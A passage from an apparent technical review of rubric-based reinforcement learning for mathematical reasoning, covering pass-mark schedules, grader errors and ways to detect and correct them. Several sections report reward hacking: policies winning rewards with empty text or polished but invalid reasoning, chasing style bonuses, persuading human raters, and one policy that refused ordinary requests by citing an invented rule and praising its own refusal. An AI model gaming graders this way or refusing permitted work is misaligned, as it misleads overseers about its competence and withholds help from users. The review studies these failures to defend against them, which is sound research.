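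With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, this reward raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points more than an ordinary weighted sum did. On most of the harder medical and science criteria, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. Updating the estimates during training accounted for about 0.5 of the 1.7 points. With two other policies, the overall differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from one training run. In a separate test, Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict and predicted it from the others. For a given criterion, their method ranked the solutions no better than a simple average of the other verdicts did.

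The estimates have a more practical use in choosing which criteria to check. The team checked only the half expected to be most informative about the current solutions, which cut calls to the judge by about half. The policy still scored within 0.1 points of one trained in the ordinary way with every criterion checked.

Item response theory suits a marking scheme whose criteria all reflect one underlying quality. In a proof, however, strength elsewhere cannot make up for a missing case. A solution could have a high estimated quality and still fail to prove the claim, so each essential step needs to be a separate condition for passing.

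### Adding criteria and comparing solutions

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, combined a growing marking scheme with comparisons between solutions. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. They began with one criterion, whether the story fits the prompt, and added another every 100 steps until there were 13.

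For each criterion, the judge compares the eight stories in a group in pairs. A story's score is the share of the other seven that it beats:

score = wins / 7

The newest criterion has half of the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. After 250 steps there are three criteria, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. By the end, the newest has 1/2 and each of the other twelve has 1/24. A story that beats every other on the newest criterion but loses every comparison on the older ones earns 0.5, the same as a story with the opposite record. That may be tolerable in fiction, but a proof that excels on the newest criterion and fails all the older ones should earn nothing.

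The experiments separate the effect of new criteria from the effect of comparisons. The fiction column gives the share of contests won against the starting model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The health column gives the improvement on HealthBench.

| Marking scheme and scoring | Fiction | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scheme, each output scored alone | 57.5% | +8.3% |
| Fixed scheme, outputs compared | 69.6% | – |
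| Growing scheme, each output scored alone | 55.7% | +13.4% |
| Growing scheme, outputs compared | 73.9% | +14.6% |

Most of the improvement came from comparisons in fiction and from the growing scheme in health. On the fiction test, the growing scheme did not help without comparisons. Motwani and colleagues point out that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to check than whether a plot is clear, so absolute scores work better for them. Many criteria for mathematical reasoning are also specific enough to check one solution at a time. If that specificity explains the difference, results for reasoning should be closer to those for health, but neither task tests a chain of deductions.

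People also preferred the new stories. Three annotators each compared 500 pairs and chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time.

The order of the criteria had no clear effect. Motwani and colleagues first arranged them from basic to advanced, then repeated the training with three random orders. On the fiction test above, the models trained with random orders won 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% of contests, at least as many as the model trained with the planned order. On a second writing benchmark, they won 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%, compared with 69.3% for the planned order. Order may matter more in mathematics, because a policy cannot justify a step it has not yet learned to write.

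Comparing solutions with each other provides a training signal however good the policy becomes, because the average score in a group is always one half. This is a weakness when the aim is soundness, because every comparison has a loser even if all eight proofs in a group are complete, and the policy may learn to imitate an irrelevant feature of the winners. If all eight are invalid, the least bad can still receive the full reward. A sensible safeguard is to compare only the solutions that have already met an absolute standard and give the rest 0.

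Comparisons also take a lot of compute. Eight solutions make 28 pairs, so judging them on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons per problem. Motwani and colleagues suggest tournaments, which would need fewer comparisons for large groups.

### Replacing criteria that the policy has mastered

A scheme that only gains criteria becomes slow to apply, and its older criteria may no longer distinguish between outputs. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a criterion when all eight outputs in a group receive full marks for it. GPT-5.4 compares the outputs and writes up to three replacements that capture the remaining differences. The judge then scores the same eight outputs on the new criteria, keeping their scores on the others. *RARE* keeps criteria that every output fails, since they may describe something the policy still has to learn.

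The main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts, and the team measured quality with twelve criteria that never changed.

| Marking scheme | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 |
| Replacements that reward a desired quality | 73.96 |
| Replacements of both kinds | 74.63 |
| Replacements that penalize an observed flaw | 75.80 |

These are averages over four training runs. Human raters compared 60 pairs of scripts and preferred the flaw-based version in 38 and the fixed version in 13. New criteria restored a difference in scores in 78% of the cases examined. The team tracked some of those cases into the second pass through the data, and about a quarter had again reached full marks.

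Changing the criteria is not enough by itself. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods that also revise criteria during training, and both scored lower than the fixed schemes they were meant to improve. They say this is because such methods can discard criteria that are still useful.

Replacing criteria requires extra care in mathematics. In the earlier problem about primes for which p² + 2 is also prime, every solution might eventually check that 3 works. If a new criterion then replaces the one requiring that check, a later solution can omit the check without being marked down, and its proof will be incomplete. In the script experiments, the policy mostly continued to meet the old requirements, but for a proof it is safer to keep each essential requirement as a condition for passing and replace only the criteria that rank passing solutions.

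Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, apply the idea to mathematical reasoning and have the policy write its own criteria. The process has four parts:

1. The policy writes several solutions to a problem.
2. Given the problem and a solution, the same model proposes criteria for good reasoning.
3. A separate, frozen model decides which solutions meet each criterion.
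4. A criterion counts only if its verdicts vary and have a correlation above 0.2 with having the right answer.

A solution earns 1 for a correct answer or −1 for an incorrect one, plus up to 1 more for meeting the criteria that count. The model also earns a reward for the share of its proposed criteria that count. Once every solution meets a criterion, that criterion stops counting because the verdicts no longer vary, so the model has to propose a more demanding one.

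Compared with an outcome reward, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 34.8% to 37.5% on AIME 2024 and from 32.5% to 33.3% on AIME 2025. With a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy did not change on AIME 2024 and rose by 0.4 points on AIME 2025. The standard did become harder to meet, as the average reward for reasoning fell during training. When the team removed the reward for writing useful criteria, that average rose instead.

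These results are about answers, and the test for a useful criterion also depends on answers. If all eight answers are right but four have flawed reasoning, correctness does not vary, so no criterion can correlate with it and none can pass the test. A reasoning score is most needed in groups like this. A criterion for soundness also fails if half of the right solutions and half of the wrong ones meet it, since the correlation is then zero. The method favors reasoning habits that lead to right answers. Its criteria include avoiding irrelevant detours, which makes a solution more efficient but not more valid.

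*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the standard has to change. A language model analyzes the policy's outputs throughout training and records recurring faults and earlier changes to the criteria. It uses this record to decide whether to correct a criterion the policy is exploiting, raise the standard on one the policy has mastered, or leave the criteria alone. After one complete run, the team trained a new policy with the final criteria from the start.

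| Criteria used in training | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial set, fixed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
| Updated without the record | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Final set, fixed from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| Updated with the record | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, updating the criteria during training raised the score by 2.3 points over the initial set. Using the final set from the start raised it by 2.0 points. The 0.3-point difference is small compared with the variation between repeated evaluations of a single trained model, which had a standard deviation of about 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from better criteria rather than from introducing them gradually.

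The updates were still useful, because Wu and colleagues found the better criteria by making them. Their reward was a graded score, which can reward small improvements. A strict pass mark could behave differently, because a policy that never reaches it learns nothing. No study in this section compares a rising pass mark with a fixed one while keeping the criteria, grader and problems the same. For reasoning quality, the case for raising the mark rests on the arithmetic of mixed groups and on results from related tasks.

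### When to raise the standard

The simplest trigger is a set number of steps. Motwani and colleagues chose their interval of 100 steps by training several models on one criterion each. The score on that criterion rose throughout the 200-step trial, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. The health experiments used an interval of 50 steps. A fixed schedule needs a trial for each new task, and it moves training to the next stage whether or not the policy has learned what it was meant to learn in the last one.

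The alternative is to wait until the policy reaches a certain level. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, use this kind of trigger to train models on problems that a user reveals piece by piece. Training starts with complete problems, and the average reward over a few steps becomes the baseline. The problems then arrive in two pieces, later in three, and so on. The number of pieces increases when

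recent average reward ≥ ρ × baseline

where ρ is a fraction between 0 and 1. With a baseline of 0.80 and ρ = 0.9, for example, the policy moves on at 0.72. Li and colleagues include ρ because conversations with more pieces are harder. If the policy had to match its score on complete problems, it might never leave the first stage. If ρ is very low, on the other hand, almost any policy qualifies and the trigger does no work. Their rewards were for right answers and for declining to answer when information was missing, so the experiment did not grade reasoning. It also changed the difficulty of the task and left the standard for success alone. The risk of setting the trigger too high applies to a pass mark as well.

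A trigger can also fire too soon by chance. Suppose a policy's true pass rate is 57%, the trigger is 60%, and the rate measured at each step varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 4 points. The measured rate will reach 60% on about 23% of steps, so a trigger that needs only one such step will almost certainly fire within 100 steps. If it needs five in a row, the chance of firing within 100 steps falls to about 4%, assuming the steps are independent.

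Chen and colleagues tested this with their image questions. The final average was 57.8 when the easy score had to stay above 0.9 for 10 steps, 60.1 when it had to for 20, and 59.7 for 30. In that experiment, moving on too soon lowered the average more than waiting a little longer did.

A policy that usually passes at the current mark may still rarely reach the next one. For example, it might outline a proof correctly 95% of the time but supply the missing lemma only 1% of the time. Raising the mark to require the lemma would reduce the share of mixed groups from 34% to 8%. Before each raise, developers should check how many recent solutions already reach the next mark. If very few do, an intermediate criterion or easier problems will help more than a higher mark.

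### How far the grader allows the mark to rise

A stricter standard leaves fewer solutions that deserve to pass, so false accepts make up more of those that do. Let p be the share of solutions that truly deserve to pass, r the share of those that the grader recognizes, and e the share of the others that it passes by mistake. The share of rewarded solutions that do not deserve the reward is

e(1 − p) / (rp + e(1 − p))

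The table uses r = 90%.

| Solutions that deserve to pass | Undeserved rewards, 3% false accepts | Undeserved rewards, 1% false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 23% | 9% |
| 5% | 39% | 17% |
| 2% | 62% | 35% |

When 2% of solutions deserve to pass and the grader wrongly accepts 3% of the rest, about 62% of the rewards go to undeserving solutions. Keeping that share to 10% would require a false-accept rate of about 0.2%. Scoring solutions in groups makes the effect on training worse, because a solution that passes alone in a group of eight has an advantage of +2.65. At the 3% rate, about 21% of groups contain a false accept, while only 14% contain a solution that passes deservedly.

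The table uses a constant false-accept rate, but the actual rate may rise with the pass mark, because telling a 10 from a 9 requires finer judgment than telling an 8 from a 2. Yuan and colleagues' grader gave 10 out of 10 to some correct answers with flawed reasoning, so no pass mark on its scale would exclude them. Once the pass mark reaches the top of the scale, further improvement has to come from a better grader, for example one retrained on the policy's latest solutions.

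### A worked schedule

The following schedule is a proposal based on the arguments above, and its thresholds are starting points for a trial. It assumes mathematics problems with known answers, groups of eight solutions and a marking scheme out of 10 for each problem. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer is right and its reasoning score reaches the pass mark, and 0 otherwise. The pass rates below count only solutions with right answers.

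1. **Start** at the highest even mark that at least 20% of the starting policy's solutions reach. If the problems are about equally hard, at least 83% of groups will then be mixed.
2. **Consider a raise** of two points when the pass rate has been at least 70% in each of the last 20 steps and at least 20% of recent solutions already reach the next mark.
3. **Check the grader** before raising the mark. Experts read 50 randomly chosen solutions that reach the next mark, and the raise goes ahead only if seven or fewer do not deserve it. A grader that is wrong about one in four of these solutions would get through this check about 5% of the time. If the check fails, the mark stays where it is while the developers improve the grader.
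4. **Measure progress separately.** Save a copy of the policy at each raise. Every 50 steps, a different judge measures the verified pass rate on 200 problems kept out of training, with criteria that never change.
5. **Step back** to the previous mark if the pass rate stays below 10% for 20 steps. If the verified pass rate is more than 5 points below its level at the raise in two measurements in a row, restore the saved copy of the policy as well. In either case, wait at least 100 steps and then try a raise of one point.

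The gap between 70% and 10% keeps the pass mark from moving up and down with every fluctuation. The last rule requires two measurements because a verified pass rate near 50% on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a single 5-point fall could be chance.

The next table shows a hypothetical run. For each point where the pass mark could be raised, the table lists the lowest pass rate at the current mark over the last 20 steps.

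| Step | Measurements | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% reach 4 and 15% reach 6 | Start at 4 |
| 240 | 72% reach 4 and 41% reach 6; 3 of 50 do not deserve it | Raise to 6 |
| 520 | 71% reach 6 and 26% reach 8; 12 of 50 do not deserve it | Stay at 6 and retrain the grader |
| 600 | 70% reach 6 and 22% reach 8; 5 of 50 do not deserve it | Raise to 8 |
| 700 | Verified pass rate was 46% at step 600, 39% at step 650 and is now 38% | Restore the policy from step 600 and return to 6 |
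| 800 | 74% reach 6 and 31% reach 7; 4 of 50 do not deserve it | Raise to 7 |

At step 520, the pass rates alone would have justified a raise, but almost a quarter of the solutions that reached the new mark should not have reached it. At step 700, the pass rate at the new mark could have looked acceptable while the separate measurement fell. If the raise to 7 fails in the same way, the developers should keep the mark at 6 and examine what the grader is accepting.

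## Finding and correcting a grader that rewards appearance

When a policy's reward rises but its verified pass rate does not, the grader may be responding to how solutions look. Three different failures can cause this:

- Empty text: the grader accepts a response with no solution in it, such as a punctuation mark or a phrase announcing that a solution will follow.
- Fluent but invalid reasoning: the grader accepts an argument because it sounds like mathematics. In the fraction problem, this could be "2 × 7 = 14" inside a confident paragraph about constraints and equations.
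- Style or length: of two equally sound solutions, the grader gives more to the one that is longer, more confident or better formatted.

A simple rule can reject most empty text, but detecting invalid reasoning requires a better grader. A grader's preference for style is the easiest of the three problems to overlook, because the solutions it favors may be sound at first.

### Accepting text with no solution in it

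Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the first failure when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock phrases that normally introduce a solution. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, a reference answer and the response, and kept marking these phrases correct.

The team then wrote ten responses that contained no answer. Four were blanks or punctuation marks, and six were opening phrases. They submitted these to a range of graders as answers to questions from five benchmarks, three of them mathematical. The table also gives each grader's agreement with people on ordinary responses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

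| Grader | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 graded responses | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, plus 20,000 nearly empty responses | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

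Qwen2.5-72B's grades matched human grades almost as closely as GPT-4o's did, but it accepted two-thirds of the empty responses. A test on ordinary solutions does not reveal this weakness.

The last row shows Zhao and colleagues' repaired grader. To make the extra examples, they had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 of the training questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labelled it incorrect. Ordinary training had already removed most of the false accepts, so the extra examples helped mainly in the worst cases.

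Other remedies were less reliable. Having the grader reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%. Removing the question from the grader's prompt worked well in mathematics, cutting the larger model's rate on one benchmark from 78.7% to 2.8%. A grader can work without the question if it only has to compare two answers, but not if it has to grade reasoning.

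### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

A grader can have many weaknesses that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a policy would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the grader accepts

This is the expected number of rewards for the pattern per step at the start of training. Their runs used 32 problems per step with eight responses to each, or 256 responses. The figures below are invented.

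| Pattern | Policy produces it | Grader accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 10% | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |
| C | 1.2% | 70% | 2.2 |

The policy produces A most often and the grader accepts B most often, but C has the highest exposure.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of empty or formulaic text. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they planted them in the policy's fine-tuning data. They made three versions of the starting policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This kept a pattern's planted frequency independent of how readily a grader accepted it.

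There were 36 main training runs of 300 steps, with seven graders:

- 24 runs combined four graders, hard or easy problems, and the three starting policies.
- Nine runs tested three more graders on hard problems.
- Three control runs used policies with no planted patterns.

The grader supplied the only reward. A pattern counted as exploited when wrong responses that fit the pattern and that the grader accepted rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

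In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in six of those runs and was the pattern the policy produced most often in two. In five, it led on neither acceptance rate nor frequency, as with pattern C.

A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One grader, trained specifically to check answers, was 97.9% accurate, and policies exploited it in all three hard-problem runs. The model it was built from was 93.3% accurate, and only one of three policies exploited it. The more accurate grader accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems.

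The team also recorded predictions before ten further runs. Six of these used only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one and either acceptance or frequency alone predicted the other. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six. In the other four runs, a rule blocked one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of them.

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first exploit. Once that exploit appears in most responses in each group, another that the grader accepts more often can replace it, as happened in several runs.

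In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. This threshold probably depends on the length of the runs. The first pattern received between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold, and doubling the exposure made it take hold roughly twice as fast. A pattern that stays harmless for 300 steps might therefore take hold if the run lasts 1,000.

The evidence is strong on the order of exploitation but not on how often exploitation would happen naturally. Planted text replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, and the controls showed no exploitation. All 12 affected runs also began from the same three policies.

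### Why hard problems are riskier

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. GRPO helps explain the difference because it scores each response relative to the others in its group. An empty response gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one of eight to pass, but only +0.58 on an easy problem where five honest solutions also pass.

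The grader also rejects the pattern some of the time, and each rejection counts against it. If the grader accepts a share q of all responses and a share a of those with the pattern, the pattern's average advantage is approximately

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. A pattern that they accept half the time would have an average advantage of +0.75 on the hard problems and −0.29 on the easy ones, so training would encourage it on hard problems and discourage it on easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from partly different sources, which may account for some of the difference.

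These graders only compared answers with a reference, so some of the results apply less directly to grading reasoning. If a program checks the answer first, empty text earns nothing, however the reasoning grader scores it. Empty text could still earn reward on proofs and other tasks where a language model alone determines the reward.

The exposure formula also applies to flawed reasoning, which the policy produces without planted examples. Suppose 5% of a policy's solutions reach the right answer but leave out a necessary case, and the grader misses the omission 20% of the time. The exposure is then 256 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 2.6. In the experiment, the exposure for empty text that the policy produced on its own would have been below 0.03 even if the grader had accepted every instance. A mistake that the policy already makes often can therefore be more dangerous than a rare response that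 the grader always accepts. The threshold of 1.92 does not carry over, though, because an omission takes a different form in each problem and the policy may not learn it as quickly as a fixed phrase.

### Crediting fluent but invalid steps

Step scorers are especially prone to accepting plausible mistakes. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used step scorer, accepted 69.3% of wrong steps on one benchmark and rejected only 4.3% of correct ones.

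The paper attributes this partly to the training data. In the 800,000 human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of whole solutions are. A scorer trained to label each step separately can therefore do well by favoring the label "correct".

Their method, PRISM, trains the scorer on pairs instead. Each pair has the same opening, followed by one correct and one wrong next step, and the loss is

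−log σ(score of correct step − score of wrong step)

where σ converts the difference into a probability. The loss falls as the correct step's score rises above the wrong one's. Existing labels supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get about 220,000, the team took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong because they came too early. A quadratic equation's root, for example, is a bad next step before the algebra that produces it.

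| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| After PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The value of this trade depends on how common wrong steps are. If 10 of 100 steps are wrong, PRISM accepts about two fewer wrong steps but rejects about eight more correct ones. It reduces total errors only when more than about 27% of steps are wrong.

The false rejects add up over a long solution. If a solution passes only when every step does, and the errors are independent, a sound ten-step solution's chance of passing falls from 65% before PRISM to 26% after. With one wrong step, the chance falls proportionally more, from 47% to 14%, so a solution that passes after PRISM is more likely to be sound.

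Agrawal and colleagues argue that false accepts are worse than false rejects, and prove it for choosing one solution from many candidates. If a fifth of the candidates are sound and the grader accepts all of these but also half of the flawed ones, the chosen solution is sound only a third of the time, however many candidates there are. A grader that rejects half of the sound solutions but never accepts a flawed one will accept a sound one if there are enough candidates. In GRPO, however, a false reject also trains the model to be less likely to produce that sound solution again.

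Their training results were mixed. When PRISM replaced the original scorer as the reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose from 31.2% to 42.5% on grade-school problems and from 14.2% to 15.8% on a harder set. On two other benchmarks it fell slightly, from 6.3% to 5.9% and from 5.0% to 4.0%. The method discards pairs in which the scorer ranks the wrong step above the correct one, on the grounds that they are too hard to learn from. This may limit its effect, because these pairs are the scorer's clearest mistakes.

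In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME competition problems with a step scorer as the only reward. Its reward rose above 0.9 out of 1, while its accuracy stayed below 4%. Training against one scorer produced elaborate but flawed reasoning, and training against another produced very short text that avoided errors by saying almost nothing. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to style. Such a small policy can solve few AIME problems, so it had little to gain from honest attempts.

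### Preferences for style and gaps in the marking scheme

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built preferences for style into the reward to study them. One grader applied a marking scheme, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a particular feature, such as certain words, a set format or praise for itself. Because the researchers knew each response's score without the bonus, they could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus instead of quality.

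Qwen3-4B exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. On medical questions, it began to exploit a bonus for blessing phrases at about step 68 and one for self-praise at about step 460. The policy usually found a feature sooner if good responses already tended to have it. This suggests a particular risk for reasoning, where careful solutions often include checks. A grader that favors the appearance of checking may reward real checks at first and empty ones later.

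Ordinary training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Marking schemes can also go wrong without a planted bias. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured how many of the training grader's credits for newly credited criteria were unanimously rejected by a panel of three other models.

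| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

(The arrows run from the first measurement to the end of training.)

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, each with a counterpart in mathematics. In the first, graders credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only one, like treating a proof that the prime 3 works as proof that no other prime does. In the second, they inferred a claim that the response never made, as a grader might fill in a missing step in a proof. In the third, they accepted a statement on the right topic in place of the specific one required.

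Training the medical policy with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve every problem. Using the marking scheme, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of questions. Without the scheme, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the scheme's marks were for including something and about 9% for avoiding a fault. A scheme for proofs with the same imbalance would reward a long list of true statements, even if they didn't prove the claim.

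### Graders that reason before scoring

Giving the grader time to reason might help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests, not mathematics. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 graders to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained policies with these graders and scored the policies' outputs with the reference judge.

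| Grader | Agreement with the reference judge | Policy's final score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking schemes | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, with reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, with reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | High |

An agreement score of 100 is perfect. The second and fourth graders agreed with the reference judge about equally well, but the policies trained with them turned out very different. Every policy earned high rewards from its own grader.

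The high score in the last row was misleading. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one such policy, they found that it refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them, and praised its own refusal. The reference judge still accepted these responses after the team rewrote its instructions to warn against the tactic. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where the policy scored about 90% in creative writing.

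Reasoning made the grader harder to fool in simple ways, but the policy then found a method that fooled several models at once. The grader had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, so the two may have shared a weakness.

### When people are the graders

People can also mistake a persuasive answer for a right one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators, but no better at answering questions about long stories or solving programming problems.

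The 2026 ICLR Blogposts critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious problems in the experiment's code. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The policy received stories cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. With full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% instead of falling slightly.

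The critique goes too far in blaming the original effect entirely on the missing text. When its team removed the text again while keeping their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Something else they had changed, perhaps the model, must also have mattered. The team reran only one of the original settings and did not repeat the tests with people.

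The ICLR Blogposts critique accepts that training on human approval can reward persuasion, and disputes only how well this experiment showed it. A grader of reasoning needs enough information to tell right from wrong, because without it the grader can reward only what sounds right.

### A routine for checking the grader

The first three checks below can take place before training, and all of them should continue as the policy changes.

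**Matched solutions.** Developers write sound and unsound solutions to the same problems, each in a plain and a polished style. The table shows invented pass rates for one grader.

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 84% | 92% |
| Unsound | 12% | 38% |

The grader's balanced accuracy would be 90% on a test with only polished sound solutions and plain unsound ones, and 73% with the styles reversed. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) made unsound solutions in the same style by having a language model insert an error into the middle of a correct solution. Reviewers found that 98% of a sample kept the original style. A test built this way misses kinds of error that nobody thought to insert, so it should also include real mistakes from the latest policy.

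**Rewording.** The grader scores a solution before and after changes that should not matter, such as redundant steps, expressions of confidence or a different order for independent steps. If the score is an average over k steps, adding m more changes it by

m/(k + m) × (average score of the new steps − average score of the old ones)

Adding five steps that each score 0.9 to a solution whose five steps average 0.6 raises its average to 0.75. Shihab and colleagues found that redundant steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of solutions. People should check the reworded solutions, because reordering damaged the reasoning in 11.3% of one sample.

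Passing this test does not show that a grader can detect bad reasoning. In Tiwari and colleagues' tests, rephrasing barely changed the same scorer's verdicts, but neither did attaching the solution to an unrelated question. (They used the lowest step score instead of an average, which may be why they found less sensitivity to length.)

To estimate exposure, developers sample solutions from the current policy, count how many contain each suspicious pattern, and multiply each count by the grader's false-accept rate for that pattern. This check misses patterns that nobody has listed and patterns too rare to appear in the sample. A pattern that occurs in 0.1% of solutions has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000.

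A second grader, built on a model from a different family and never used in training, scores the same solutions. A growing gap between the two graders' scores is a warning that the training grader may be rewarding appearance, and people should read the solutions on which the graders disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that the training grader is sound, because one trick can fool both graders, as in the experiment with reasoning graders.

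To check the grader, experts can read a sample of solutions without knowing their scores or which version of the policy wrote them. They need the full problem and enough time to check each step. The sample should include both accepted and rejected solutions. Small samples can miss rare faults. If 5% of accepted solutions are flawed, a random sample of 60 accepted solutions will contain no flawed ones about 5% of the time. A good imitation of a proof can also persuade experts, so two should read each difficult solution separately.

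Developers plot the training reward and the verified pass rate throughout training, and investigate when the reward keeps rising but the pass rate levels off or falls. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with a weak grader, the reward was still near its peak at the end of the run, but the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. This comparison misses any exploit that also works on the judge used to measure the verified pass rate, and it reveals other exploits only after they have affected training.

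Reading training logs can help show when the problem began. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and narrows down when the change started. It found the onset in all six of their runs, with a total error of 120 steps. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the onset in three runs. The agent was not given the planted feature or the score without the bonus. However, each run had only one planted bias, and real graders have many.

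### Correcting the grader

Once a check has found an exploit, developers should restore a copy of the policy from before the exploit became common, since the current policy will keep using it. They should then train the grader to reject solutions that use the exploit and accept sound solutions in the same style. Without the sound solutions, the grader may learn to reject the style, or simply become stricter, as PRISM's scorer did.

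If the marking scheme is at fault, its criteria need to change. A criterion such as "shows that 3 works and that no other prime does" should be split in two, so that a proof of only one part doesn't earn the marks for both. Schemes that mostly give marks for including particular content also need penalties for false claims and irrelevant material.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends checking criteria with programs where possible and, for the other criteria, showing the grader only the evidence it needs. If the grader sees only one step and the facts that step depends on, praise at the end of the solution cannot affect the score. But the grader could then miss a contradiction between distant steps, so one criterion should still cover the whole argument.

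*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step and scores every solution in a group on the rest. This makes it harder for a policy to earn rewards with a fixed template. For proofs, the criteria for essential steps should always remain.

After any correction, developers need to repeat the checks, because blocking one exploit can leave others open. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

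## Choosing between private reasoning and the written solution

For each problem, a reasoning model usually writes working notes, in which it tries ideas, makes mistakes and starts again, and then a solution for a reader. Papers call the notes the chain of thought, though some use that term for any written reasoning. A reward for good reasoning can depend on either text, and the two can differ. In the fraction problem, a policy could guess in its notes by multiplying 2 by 7, find that 14 happens to work, and then write a complete solution with the proper algebra.

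### Which text existing systems grade

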